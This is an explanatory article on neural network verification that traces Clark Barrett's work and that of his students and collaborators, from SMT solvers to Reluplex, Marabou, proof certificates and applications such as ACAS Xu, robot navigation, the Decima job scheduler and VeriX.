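# Clark Barrett's students and collaborators and the growth of neural network verification

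## Clark Barrett and the problem of verifying a neural network

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of trained neural networks. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and either proves that the network has the property for every input in a given set or finds an input that violates it. Clark Barrett, a computer scientist at Stanford University, co-developed one of the field's early methods, Reluplex, in 2017. He came to the field from automated reasoning, the study of programs that answer logical and mathematical questions.

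Barrett earned his doctorate at Stanford in 2003 under David Dill, later a co-author of Reluplex. His dissertation, *Checking Validity of Quantifier-Free Formulas in Combinations of First-Order Theories* (2003), rebuilt the theory behind the Stanford Validity Checker, a program that tests whether a logical formula holds in every case. Engineers had used the program on processor designs and an automobile airbag controller. The dissertation was part of the early work on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers or other data. His Stanford University profile page, *Clark Barrett*, credits the dissertation with introducing the technique. However, the Computer Aided Verification (CAV) conference gave its 2021 award for SMT to 21 people, and CAV (2021) reports that several groups came up with the idea independently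 in 2002, so shared credit is the safer reading. At New York University, Barrett then built CVC4, an SMT solver descended from the Stanford program, with colleagues there and at the University of Iowa. He returned to Stanford in 2016, where he has co-directed the Center for AI Safety since 2019 and directed the Center for Automated Reasoning since 2021. CAV honored him again in 2024, along with his four co-authors on Reluplex.

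### What a verifier computes

For a verifier, a neural network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The relevant one here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The weights are set during training and don't change afterward, and running the network is ordinary arithmetic.

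A verification query consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a description of bad outputs. The solver looks for an x in X for which f(x) is bad. If one exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable), and the solver can return that input. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which proves that no allowed input produces a bad output.

Before a network can be verified, somebody has to state the required property mathematically, which for many tasks nobody can do. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show a dog would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties. A standard one is local robustness, which means that no change to an input within a fixed small distance alters the network's decision. Formally, a network is δ-locally robust at x if it gives the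 same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. This norm measures the largest change in any single coordinate, so every pixel in an image may shift by up to δ at once. The input set is then a small box around x, and the bad outputs are those that give a different label. A network can be locally robust at x and still be wrong, for example if it labels a dog as a cat throughout the box.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Barrett co-wrote, covers only sound methods, several of which are incomplete because they use approximations to save time. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues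 proved their procedure sound and complete, but they ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that rounding errors left the program itself without a guarantee of soundness.

### Why testing cannot replace proof

Barrett had already contrasted simulation with formal verification in his dissertation, which dealt with hardware. Simulation compares a chip design with its specification in as many states as time allows, but it cannot cover every state of a large design. Formal verification tries to prove that the two agree in every state. A chip has finitely many states, but a neural network's inputs range over a continuous set, so no list of tests can cover them all.

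Katz and colleagues faced this with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which engineers had built a prototype out of 45 small networks. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But each network has five inputs, and an even grid of 1.5 million points in five dimensions has only about 17 values per input.

Nor is it safe to assume that a network behaves between two tests as it does at them. Take the function

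(h/w) · [ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − w) + ReLU(x − 2w)].

A network with three ReLUs can compute a function that is 0 for every negative x, rises to h at x = w, and returns to 0 from x = 2w onward. The width w can be arbitrarily small and the height h arbitrarily large, so a network can have an error of any size between two test inputs, however close together, and still pass both tests. Testing is still a good way to find faults, but it cannot show that there are none.

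### One split in a network with two hidden nodes

Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but ReLUs make verification difficult. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network becomes a single linear formula. If linear inequalities also describe the allowed inputs and the bad outputs, the query becomes a linear program, which fast algorithms can solve. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

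A very small network is enough to show how verifiers avoid going through all the combinations. It has one input x, two hidden nodes and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that the output stays below 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its maximum output is 1 and the property holds. A verifier has to prove this from the network's weights.

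The approach that takes the least computation is to push ranges through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but useless here, because it doesn't rule out an output of 1.5 or more. It is too wide because the calculation treats the two nodes as independent. The upper bound of 2 adds their maxima, but the first node reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

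A case split divides the query into two parts, one where the first ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. In the first part x is between 0 and 1, and in the second x is between −1 and 0 (the boundary point can go in both). This gives the following ranges.

| | No split | First ReLU active | First ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
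| ReLU(−x) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Output | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The output stays at or below 1 in each half, so neither half contains a violation. The whole query is therefore UNSAT, which proves the property. One split was enough for two ReLUs because fixing the first also fixed the second.

If the property were instead that the output stays below 0.9, the same split would give a range of 0 to 1 in each half, which is not enough to prove or disprove the property. But the split leaves no ReLU undecided. In the first half the network is f(x) = x, so a linear program can find an input that violates the property, such as x = 0.95, and the answer is SAT.

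Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each node's value. The interval arithmetic above is its crudest form. Branch and bound alternates bound propagation with splitting the query into parts until every part is settled. The query is SAT if any part contains a violation and UNSAT if none does. Most modern verifiers use branch and bound, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026).

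Larger networks bring complications that don't arise in the example. The example is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which ReLU the verifier splits first, but *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy network in which one choice leads to further branching and the other avoids it. The split in the example also narrowed x directly, because the first node's input is x itself. Deeper in a network, a condition on one node may not tighten the bounds on the others. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a verifier may have to include the condition in the bound calculation for the split to help.

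### NP-completeness

No known method is fast on every query, and there is a theoretical reason to expect that finding one will be hard. Katz and colleagues argued in an appendix that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates into it quickly. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for all of them, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

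Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Subtracting a value from 1 negates it. For a clause with values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

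1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all the clauses and ask whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A solver that answers this question about the network has answered the original question about the logic.

There is a snag, which is that a network accepts 0.4 as readily as 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added extra nodes to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these nodes let other values through, and replaced them with

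ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. (This is the two-node network from the example, moved half a unit to the right and half a unit down.) They also found a gap in the other half of the argument. Katz and colleagues had offered the violating input itself as the quickly checkable evidence, without showing that its numbers are short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active and inactive ReLUs instead, since a linear program can do the rest. They saw no reason to doubt the theorem, only its proof, and Katz and colleagues repaired the first of the two flaws separately in an extended version.

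If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however large the rest of the network grows. Restricting the network's shape helps very little. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks only four nodes wide, if they may be deep. These results concern the search for a violation. Proving that there is none is the complementary problem, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard, even for two-layer networks. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input it provides through the network, but an UNSAT answer may have no short proof.

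All of this is about the worst case. SMT solvers are routinely used on NP-complete problems and often finish in reasonable time, so Katz and colleagues had reason to hope the same would be true for neural networks.

### The state of verification before 2017

Earlier results gave little reason for that hope. Katz and colleagues wrote that dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. They took the figure from Pulina and Tacchella, who had studied networks with smooth, S-shaped activation functions in 2010 and 2012. Pulina and Tacchella replaced each curve with straight pieces, gave the result to an SMT solver, and refined the pieces whenever the solver found a violation that did not occur in the real network.

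Two other groups had worked on local robustness in 2016, but both methods had limitations. Bastani and colleagues considered only neighborhoods small enough that every ReLU stays in one state. This reduces the problem to a linear program but only approximates the property. Huang and colleagues replaced the continuous neighborhood with a finite set of points, layer by layer, so their guarantee depends on whether those points represent the rest of the neighborhood.

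This history comes from researchers who were introducing a rival method and stood to benefit if existing tools did badly. But they did test general-purpose solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, using eight simple satisfiable queries and a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two queries each, while Z3 and CVC4, the solver from Barrett's own group, solved none. Katz and colleagues attributed these poor results to slow exact arithmetic and the lack of a direct way to express a ReLU. Gurobi, an optimization program that uses floating-point arithmetic, solved three queries in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, the three it solved were those where it could avoid a case split.

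## Reluplex and Marabou, from algorithm to working tool

Gurobi timed out whenever it had to split cases, and Reluplex avoids this by delaying splits as long as possible. The name combines "ReLU" with "simplex", a standard algorithm for linear programs.

### How Reluplex extends simplex

Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations while keeping every variable between a lower and an upper bound. It stores the equations in a table called the tableau, with basic variables alone on the left and non-basic variables on the right. It starts with every variable at 0, even if that breaks some bounds. In an update, simplex changes a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables from their equations. To change a basic variable, it first swaps it with a non-basic one in a step called a pivot, which rearranges an equation, for example from p = q + r to q = p − r. If a basic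 variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable has room to bring it back, the answer is UNSAT. If every variable is within its bounds, the answer is SAT.

A ReLU doesn't fit into this scheme because it isn't linear. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each hidden node two variables. The backward variable b holds the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the forward variable f is the value that the next layer uses. The two should satisfy f = ReLU(b), but simplex doesn't enforce this, so their values can temporarily violate it. Once all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks a pair that violates the equation and repairs it by setting f to ReLU(b) or b to f. If the repair pushes other variables out of bounds, simplex corrects them and the cycle repeats.

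Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing its input and output variables five times, a limit that Katz and colleagues found by experiment. Without a limit, two repairs could keep undoing each other forever.

### The run on two hidden nodes

Katz and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on the two-node network from the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They checked whether the output y can lie between 0.5 and 1 when the input x is between 0 and 1. They wrote that the network's output always equals its input, but it computes the absolute value of x, which equals x only when x is not negative, as in their query.

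The network gives three equations: b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂. Reluplex adds a variable for the error in each equation, such as a₃ = y − f₁ − f₂, and sets both of its bounds to 0. If an equation doesn't hold, its error variable is out of bounds, which simplex can correct.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
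| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ ReLU(b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Once y is 0.5, a₃ is also 0.5, which is outside its bounds. Since a₃ is basic, Reluplex has to pivot before changing it, rearranging its equation to f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃. It then sets a₃ back to 0, which raises f₁ to 0.5. The only ReLU repair is the change to b₁. The run ends with input and output both at 0.5, so Reluplex returns SAT without splitting.

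Reluplex uses bounds to prove that a query is UNSAT. Suppose the query had required an output between 1.5 and 2. Since x is at most 1, so are b₁ and f₁. Since x is at least 0, b₂ is at most 0, which makes the second ReLU inactive and f₂ equal to 0. So y is at most 1, which contradicts the lower bound of 1.5, again without a split. When a contradiction appears after several splits, Reluplex identifies which of them caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits was the cause, Reluplex can undo the last three at once. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

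### The ACAS Xu experiment

The developers of ACAS Xu had mostly worked with a lookup table that matched sensor readings to advice. The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concern about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, two of Barrett's co-authors on Reluplex, were among the engineers who tried replacing it with a neural network. They later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster. These need less than 3 MB in total, and there is one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

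Reluplex solved all eight of the queries that most of the general-purpose solvers had failed to solve, seven of them in under ten seconds and the last in 93 seconds. Gurobi was faster on the three queries it solved. Because all eight were satisfiable, the comparison doesn't show how well the solvers prove that no violation exists.

Ten more properties tested that. The times in the table are totals over all the networks and exclude queries that timed out.

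| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | all proved | 3 |
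| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, a second network: clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 6 |

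With each network counted separately, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 queries, found violations in 36 and timed out on five. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, and the property was wrong to rule this out. The violation of property 8 was a real error, a disagreement with the lookup table, but simulations had already revealed it.

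Some of the proofs also cover less than their descriptions suggest. Property 1 is fairly weak because it only requires a low score for clear of conflict, and the network may still give a different advisory that scores even lower. Property 3 only covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Property 7 covers far more of the input space, but the attempt to prove it timed out.

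The same pattern appeared in tests of local robustness, which used a single network. At one input point, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Katz and colleagues also tried a global version, which requires similar outputs for every pair of nearby inputs. Checking it takes two copies of the network in one query, and they managed it only on small networks.

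The experiment supports their main claim, that Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. It doesn't show that an aircraft using these networks would be safe, because each proof covers only the scores that one network gives at one moment. The proofs don't account for faulty sensors or for what happens when an aircraft follows a series of advisories. Katz and colleagues suggested combining Reluplex with existing work on aircraft motion to check whether following the advice prevents collisions.

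### From Marabou to Marabou 2.0

Marabou, first released in 2019, was a complete rewrite of Reluplex. Reluplex had passed its linear equations to an external solver, GLPK, and translating queries back and forth slowed it down, so Marabou got its own simplex engine. Marabou also accepted activation functions besides ReLU, as long as they were made of straight pieces. Its biggest conceptual change was to use the network's layers to compute bounds, where Reluplex had looked at only one constraint at a time.

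Marabou took its method for computing bounds from ReluVal, a rival verifier, which expresses the bounds on each hidden node as formulas in the network's inputs. In the developers' own tests on ACAS Xu, ReluVal still generally outperformed Marabou on four processor cores, and the developers concluded that Marabou needed more reasoning of this kind. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average. To use many cores, Marabou gave each query a short time limit. If time ran out, it divided the input region into parts and gave each part a longer limit. This could help even on one machine, because smaller regions give tighter bounds.

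In Marabou 2.0, bound propagation became part of every stage of the search. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe seven ways of computing bounds. The default, known as DeepPoly or CROWN, came from other research groups. It encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input b lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(b) ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

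In the two-node network with x between −1 and 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x, so the output is at most 1. This proves that it stays below 1.5 without the split that interval arithmetic needed. Marabou recalculates such bounds at each new stage and uses them immediately in the search.

The repair procedure changed too. Repairing one ReLU at a time can break others, so Marabou 2.0 by default uses DeepSoI, which tries to reduce the total violation of all the ReLUs to 0. If the linear constraints already ensure that f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, the violation of one ReLU is

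min(f, f − b),

which is 0 exactly when f = ReLU(b). A linear program can't minimize a sum of such terms directly. DeepSoI therefore picks a state for every ReLU and counts f − b for the active ones and f for the inactive ones, which makes the total linear. If the smallest possible total is above 0, it changes some of the states at random and tries again.

The property that the two-node network's output stays below 0.9 is false. A violation needs f₁ + f₂ ≥ 0.9. With both ReLUs active, the total is (f₁ − x) + (f₂ + x) = f₁ + f₂, which can't fall below 0.9. With the second one inactive, the total is (f₁ − x) + f₂, which reaches 0 at x = 1. The output there is 1, so this input violates the property. Unlike a case split, a choice of states doesn't commit the search to those states. When Marabou has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

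Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure. Marabou 2.0 can also run several copies of DeepSoI on the same query with different random seeds, or pass the query to Gurobi, which does well on some queries where Marabou's own search does badly. By 2024, even Reluplex's direct successor no longer used the 2017 repair rules by default, and its default bounds also came from other work. Marabou still treated a network as linear constraints plus ReLUs and postponed splits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, still describes the original procedure in nearly the same terms as the 2017 paper.

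### Rounding errors and proof certificates

The most serious objection to these tools is that their proofs may be wrong. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Exact arithmetic avoids these rounding errors but, according to Katz and colleagues, is at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots. Reluplex instead checked its tableau against the original equations after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt it if the accumulated error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. These checks made wrong answers less likely but did not rule them out.

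Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make verifiers wrong in practice. Their method efficiently searched for inputs showing that a network was not robust after a complete verifier had declared that it was. They also built networks designed to make an incomplete verifier give false results. Rounding errors can arise both in the verifier's calculations and when the network runs.

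Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, cited this work as a reason for Marabou to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. To prove UNSAT answers, which come with no input to test, they used a version of the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. The lemma says that if a set of linear equations has no solution within the given bounds, then some weighted sum of them is a single equation that clearly has no solution within those bounds.

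The two-node network provides an example. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive, and the query asks for an output of at least 1.5. The equations include

x − b₁ = 0, f₁ − b₁ = 0 and f₁ + f₂ − y = 0.

Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives x + f₂ − y = 0. But x is at most 1, f₂ is 0 and y is at least 1.5, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0. The weights 1, −1 and 1 are the certificate, and the checker only has to multiply and add. For a query with splits, the full proof is a tree with a certificate at the end of each branch. Bounds that Marabou derives from a ReLU need short proofs of their own.

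The checker could have bugs too, so in 2025 Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, to write a checker for Marabou's proofs and prove the checker correct.

Proofs tend to be extremely large, so in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to shrink them. Producing proofs also conflicts with speed. Many verifiers handle large networks by replacing them with simpler approximations, but Elboher, Isac and colleagues point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* that existing proof-producing verifiers could not do this.

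A certificate also addresses only one of the two sources of rounding error. It protects against mistakes in the verifier's arithmetic, but it proves a statement about the network as an exact mathematical function. The network that runs on an aircraft computer may behave slightly differently because its own arithmetic is rounded. Jia and Rinard argued that reliable verification has to account for both sources.

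### Learning from proofs

A certificate can also speed up the search. Suppose a verifier has fixed the states of ten ReLUs and finds a contradiction. It can rule out that combination, one of 1,024 possible. But if the certificate depends on only two of the ten, the verifier can rule out every combination in which those two have their current states, which is a quarter of the total. It stores this rule as a conflict clause, which programs for pure logic problems have long used.

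*Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (2025), by Isac, Refaeli and colleagues including Barrett and Katz, added clause learning to Marabou. The new version solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries in the test, and the baseline solved 175. On the queries that all versions solved, the best configuration cut the average time from 6,551 to 2,204 seconds. However, the baseline lacked some of Marabou's usual optimizations, because several did not yet work with clause learning. The results were mixed against the fully optimized Marabou and another verifier, NeuralSAT. Clause learning did worse on the simplest set of queries about patterns of active and inactive nodes, but better on several of the more complicated ones. NeuralSAT solved many of these queries quickly by guessing inputs that violated the property before starting its main search. With that step turned off, it ran out of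 time or memory on all of them.

Outside Barrett's circle, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *DeepCDCL* that clause learning sped up verification on most of their tests, which included ACAS Xu. Isac and colleagues argue that earlier clause-learning verifiers either learned clauses that ruled out too little or took too long to shorten them.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, by Raya Elsaleh, Liam Davis, Haoze Wu and Guy Katz, presents a method for reusing conflicts from one query in later ones. Barrett is not a co-author, but the four built the method into Marabou, where it made series of related queries up to 1.9 times faster. A conflict remains valid if the new query concerns the same network and its allowed inputs and bad outputs are subsets of the old query's. In a search for the largest δ at which a network is robust, a conflict learned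 at δ = 0.1 therefore still holds at 0.05, but one learned at 0.05 may not hold at 0.1.

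## Students and co-authors in the record of careers and papers

Two of the four people who built conflict reuse into Marabou, Guy Katz and Haoze Wu, had worked with Barrett at Stanford. Haoze Wu was Barrett's doctoral student, but Katz, Kyle Julian and Min Wu, who also co-wrote work on neural networks with Barrett, were not. Career records and author lists show who worked together and who stayed with the problem after moving on, but they can't show that the work would have gone undone without Barrett, since the same people might have taken it up elsewhere.

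### Guy Katz and the robot that turns forever

According to Katz's profile at the Young Academy of Europe, he finished his doctorate in 2015 at the Weizmann Institute under David Harel, spent 2016 and 2017 at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher hosted by Barrett, and joined the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2018. Reluplex, with Katz as first author, dates from his time at Stanford. He and Barrett kept working together after he left. Barrett's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists ten journal and conference papers by both of them from 2022 to 2024.

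Katz's group has also used Marabou in work without Barrett. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) applied it to a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Guy Amir was then Katz's doctoral student, and Harel, Katz's former adviser, was a co-author. The robot's policy is a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. It takes seven distance readings plus the angle and distance to the target, and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right. Amir and colleagues trained 780 policies with three standard algorithms and kept only those that succeeded at least 96% of the time in training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one to another.

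Amir and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy could trap the robot in an infinite loop. A loop is harder to write as a verification query than a collision because it involves several decisions in a row, and without a map it is hard to predict what the sensors will read next. They therefore considered only loops in which the robot turns on the spot. Its sensors point 30 degrees apart and each turn is also 30 degrees, so a right turn changes the readings from (l₁, l₂, …, l₇) to (l₂, …, l₇, l₈), where only l₈ is new. Turning back to the left restores the original readings.

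Eight distances are therefore enough to describe what the robot senses in both positions. The query contains two copies of the network, one for each position, and is SAT if the first can output right while the second outputs left. In that case the robot alternates forever, because the policy always gives the same output for the same input. A full circle takes twelve turns, so its query needs twelve copies. Together they have 384 ReLUs, 32 per copy, which is more than an ACAS Xu network has.

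The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per training algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits an obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Alternates between left and right forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left forever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circles right forever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Amir and colleagues also checked for obstacles slightly to the left or right. Of the 780 policies, 778 violated at least one of the six properties, even though the robot had a free direction to turn in every collision query. One of the two remaining policies was more cautious, moving forward only if the obstacle ahead was twice as far away as the other policy required. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies with violations did misbehave.

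A SAT answer shows that a bad situation exists, not that it is common, so these results are compatible with the high success rates in training. Even a policy that passes could drive in circles, because the queries cover only turning on the spot. Marabou also ran out of time on nearly three in ten of the full-circle queries, despite a limit of 12 hours each. A search that follows the network's gradients takes less computation, but it found only 1,421 collision violations, compared with Marabou's 2,126, and it can't prove that a policy has none.

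### Haoze Wu and the Decima job scheduler

Haoze Wu has the closest formal tie to Barrett. According to Wu's CV, Barrett supervised Wu's master's degree (2020) and doctorate (2024), and Wu then became an assistant professor at Amherst College. The CV lists 22 refereed papers up to 2024, of which Barrett co-authored 21 and Katz eight.

*Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) began outside Stanford, during an internship at VMware Research. It examines Decima, a neural network that decides what a shared computing cluster should run next. Decima treats each job as a graph of stages, some of which have to wait for others. It scores every stage that is ready to run and picks the highest-scoring one.

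They checked a form of fairness called strategy-proofness, which means that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating what the jobs need. Suppose Decima picks a stage of one job. In the query, the owner of another job may then multiply the stated duration and number of tasks of each ready stage by up to 20, as long as the average duration per task doesn't fall. The property is violated if any such false figures give one of that owner's stages the highest score. Unlike local robustness, strategy-proofness allows Decima's decision to change, as long as the change doesn't favor the owner who misstated the figures.

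Decima is a graph neural network, in which the stages of a job repeatedly pass information to one another. Written out as an ordinary network, it has 140 layers and typically about 11,000 activation functions for ten jobs. When a verifier computes the range of possible values layer by layer, the ranges become very wide in a network this deep. Haoze Wu and colleagues therefore also worked backward from the bad output. In their small example, a node must be −1.5 or less to produce a bad output, but the allowed inputs can only give it values between −0.1 and 1. The ranges don't overlap, which proves the property without a case split.

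Their tool, vegas, passed queries that it couldn't settle this way to Gurobi. The combination solved 233 of 298 queries within an hour each using forward bounds alone, and 275 using repeated forward and backward passes. Haoze Wu and colleagues report 257 properties proved, 20 disproved and 28 unknown. Those add up to 305, not 298, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, but fairness clearly held in most cases and failed in some. In a harder test over five scheduling decisions, they proved the property for 22 starting points and disproved it for eight.

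The failure rate doesn't measure how often someone would gain by lying on a real cluster, because Haoze Wu and colleagues chose moments when the two leading jobs had similar scores and a false figure was most likely to change the outcome. Each proof also applies to only one set of jobs.

The study is less clear as evidence of how widely Marabou is used. In *Marabou 2.0*, Wu and colleagues count it as an application of Marabou and describe how Marabou's Python interface can encode Decima. The 2022 paper presents vegas as a separate tool and leaves Marabou out of its comparisons, on the grounds that no existing verifier could handle Decima without considerable extra work. The forward-backward method did become one of Marabou's seven ways of computing bounds. The method also drew on outside expertise from Gagandeep Singh, who helped develop the DeepPoly bounds used in its forward passes and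 was a mentor on the internship and a co-author of the paper.

### Kyle Julian and the source of the test case

Julian was Kochenderfer's student, not Barrett's. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Kyle Julian* page lists Kochenderfer as the only adviser for Julian's 2020 Stanford doctorate, with the dissertation *Safe and Efficient Aircraft Guidance and Control using Neural Networks*. Julian had already worked on the subject with Kochenderfer the year before Reluplex, in *Policy compression for aircraft collision avoidance systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016), so the collaboration with Barrett did not bring Julian to it.

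The ACAS Xu networks, a realistic problem small enough to solve, came from aerospace engineers, while Barrett and Katz supplied the methods for checking them. This division of work affects how much credit Barrett's group should get.

Julian continued to work with both Barrett and Kochenderfer. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) has Julian, Haoze Wu, Barrett and Kochenderfer among its seven authors. Julian also co-authored both Marabou papers. By 2024, when CAV honored the Reluplex team, he was working at Wing, a drone delivery company.

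### Min Wu and VeriX

Min Wu joined Barrett after a doctorate at Oxford. The home page *Min Wu PhD* describes Wu as currently a postdoctoral scholar working with Barrett, and the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning's *People* page lists Wu as one of the center's two postdoctoral researchers.

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) used a verifier to explain a network's decisions. Popular explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP fit a simpler model around one input and don't guarantee that the explanation is right. If such a tool attributes a skin diagnosis entirely to the patient's lesions, but the network would diagnose the same lesions differently on darker skin, the explanation is wrong and hides a bias.

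A VeriX explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels in an image. As long as these features stay fixed, changing the others by up to ε can't alter the decision. VeriX finds the set by going through the features one at a time and listing those that are free to vary. For each feature, it uses the verifier to check whether the decision can change if this feature and everything on the list vary by up to ε while the rest stay fixed. If the result is UNSAT, the feature joins the list. If it is SAT, the feature becomes part of the explanation, and the input the verifier found is an example of how the decision could have been different. This takes one query per feature, or 784 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

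The order in which VeriX checks the features affects the explanation. Suppose a network accepts an input if x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ is greater than 3, all three features are 1, so the sum is 4, and each feature can change by up to ε = 0.4. If VeriX starts with x₃, the sum can only fall to 3.2, so x₃ is free to vary. Letting x₁ or x₂ vary as well could bring the sum down to 2.8, so both go into the explanation. If VeriX starts with x₁ and x₂ instead, it can free both, and the explanation is x₃ alone.

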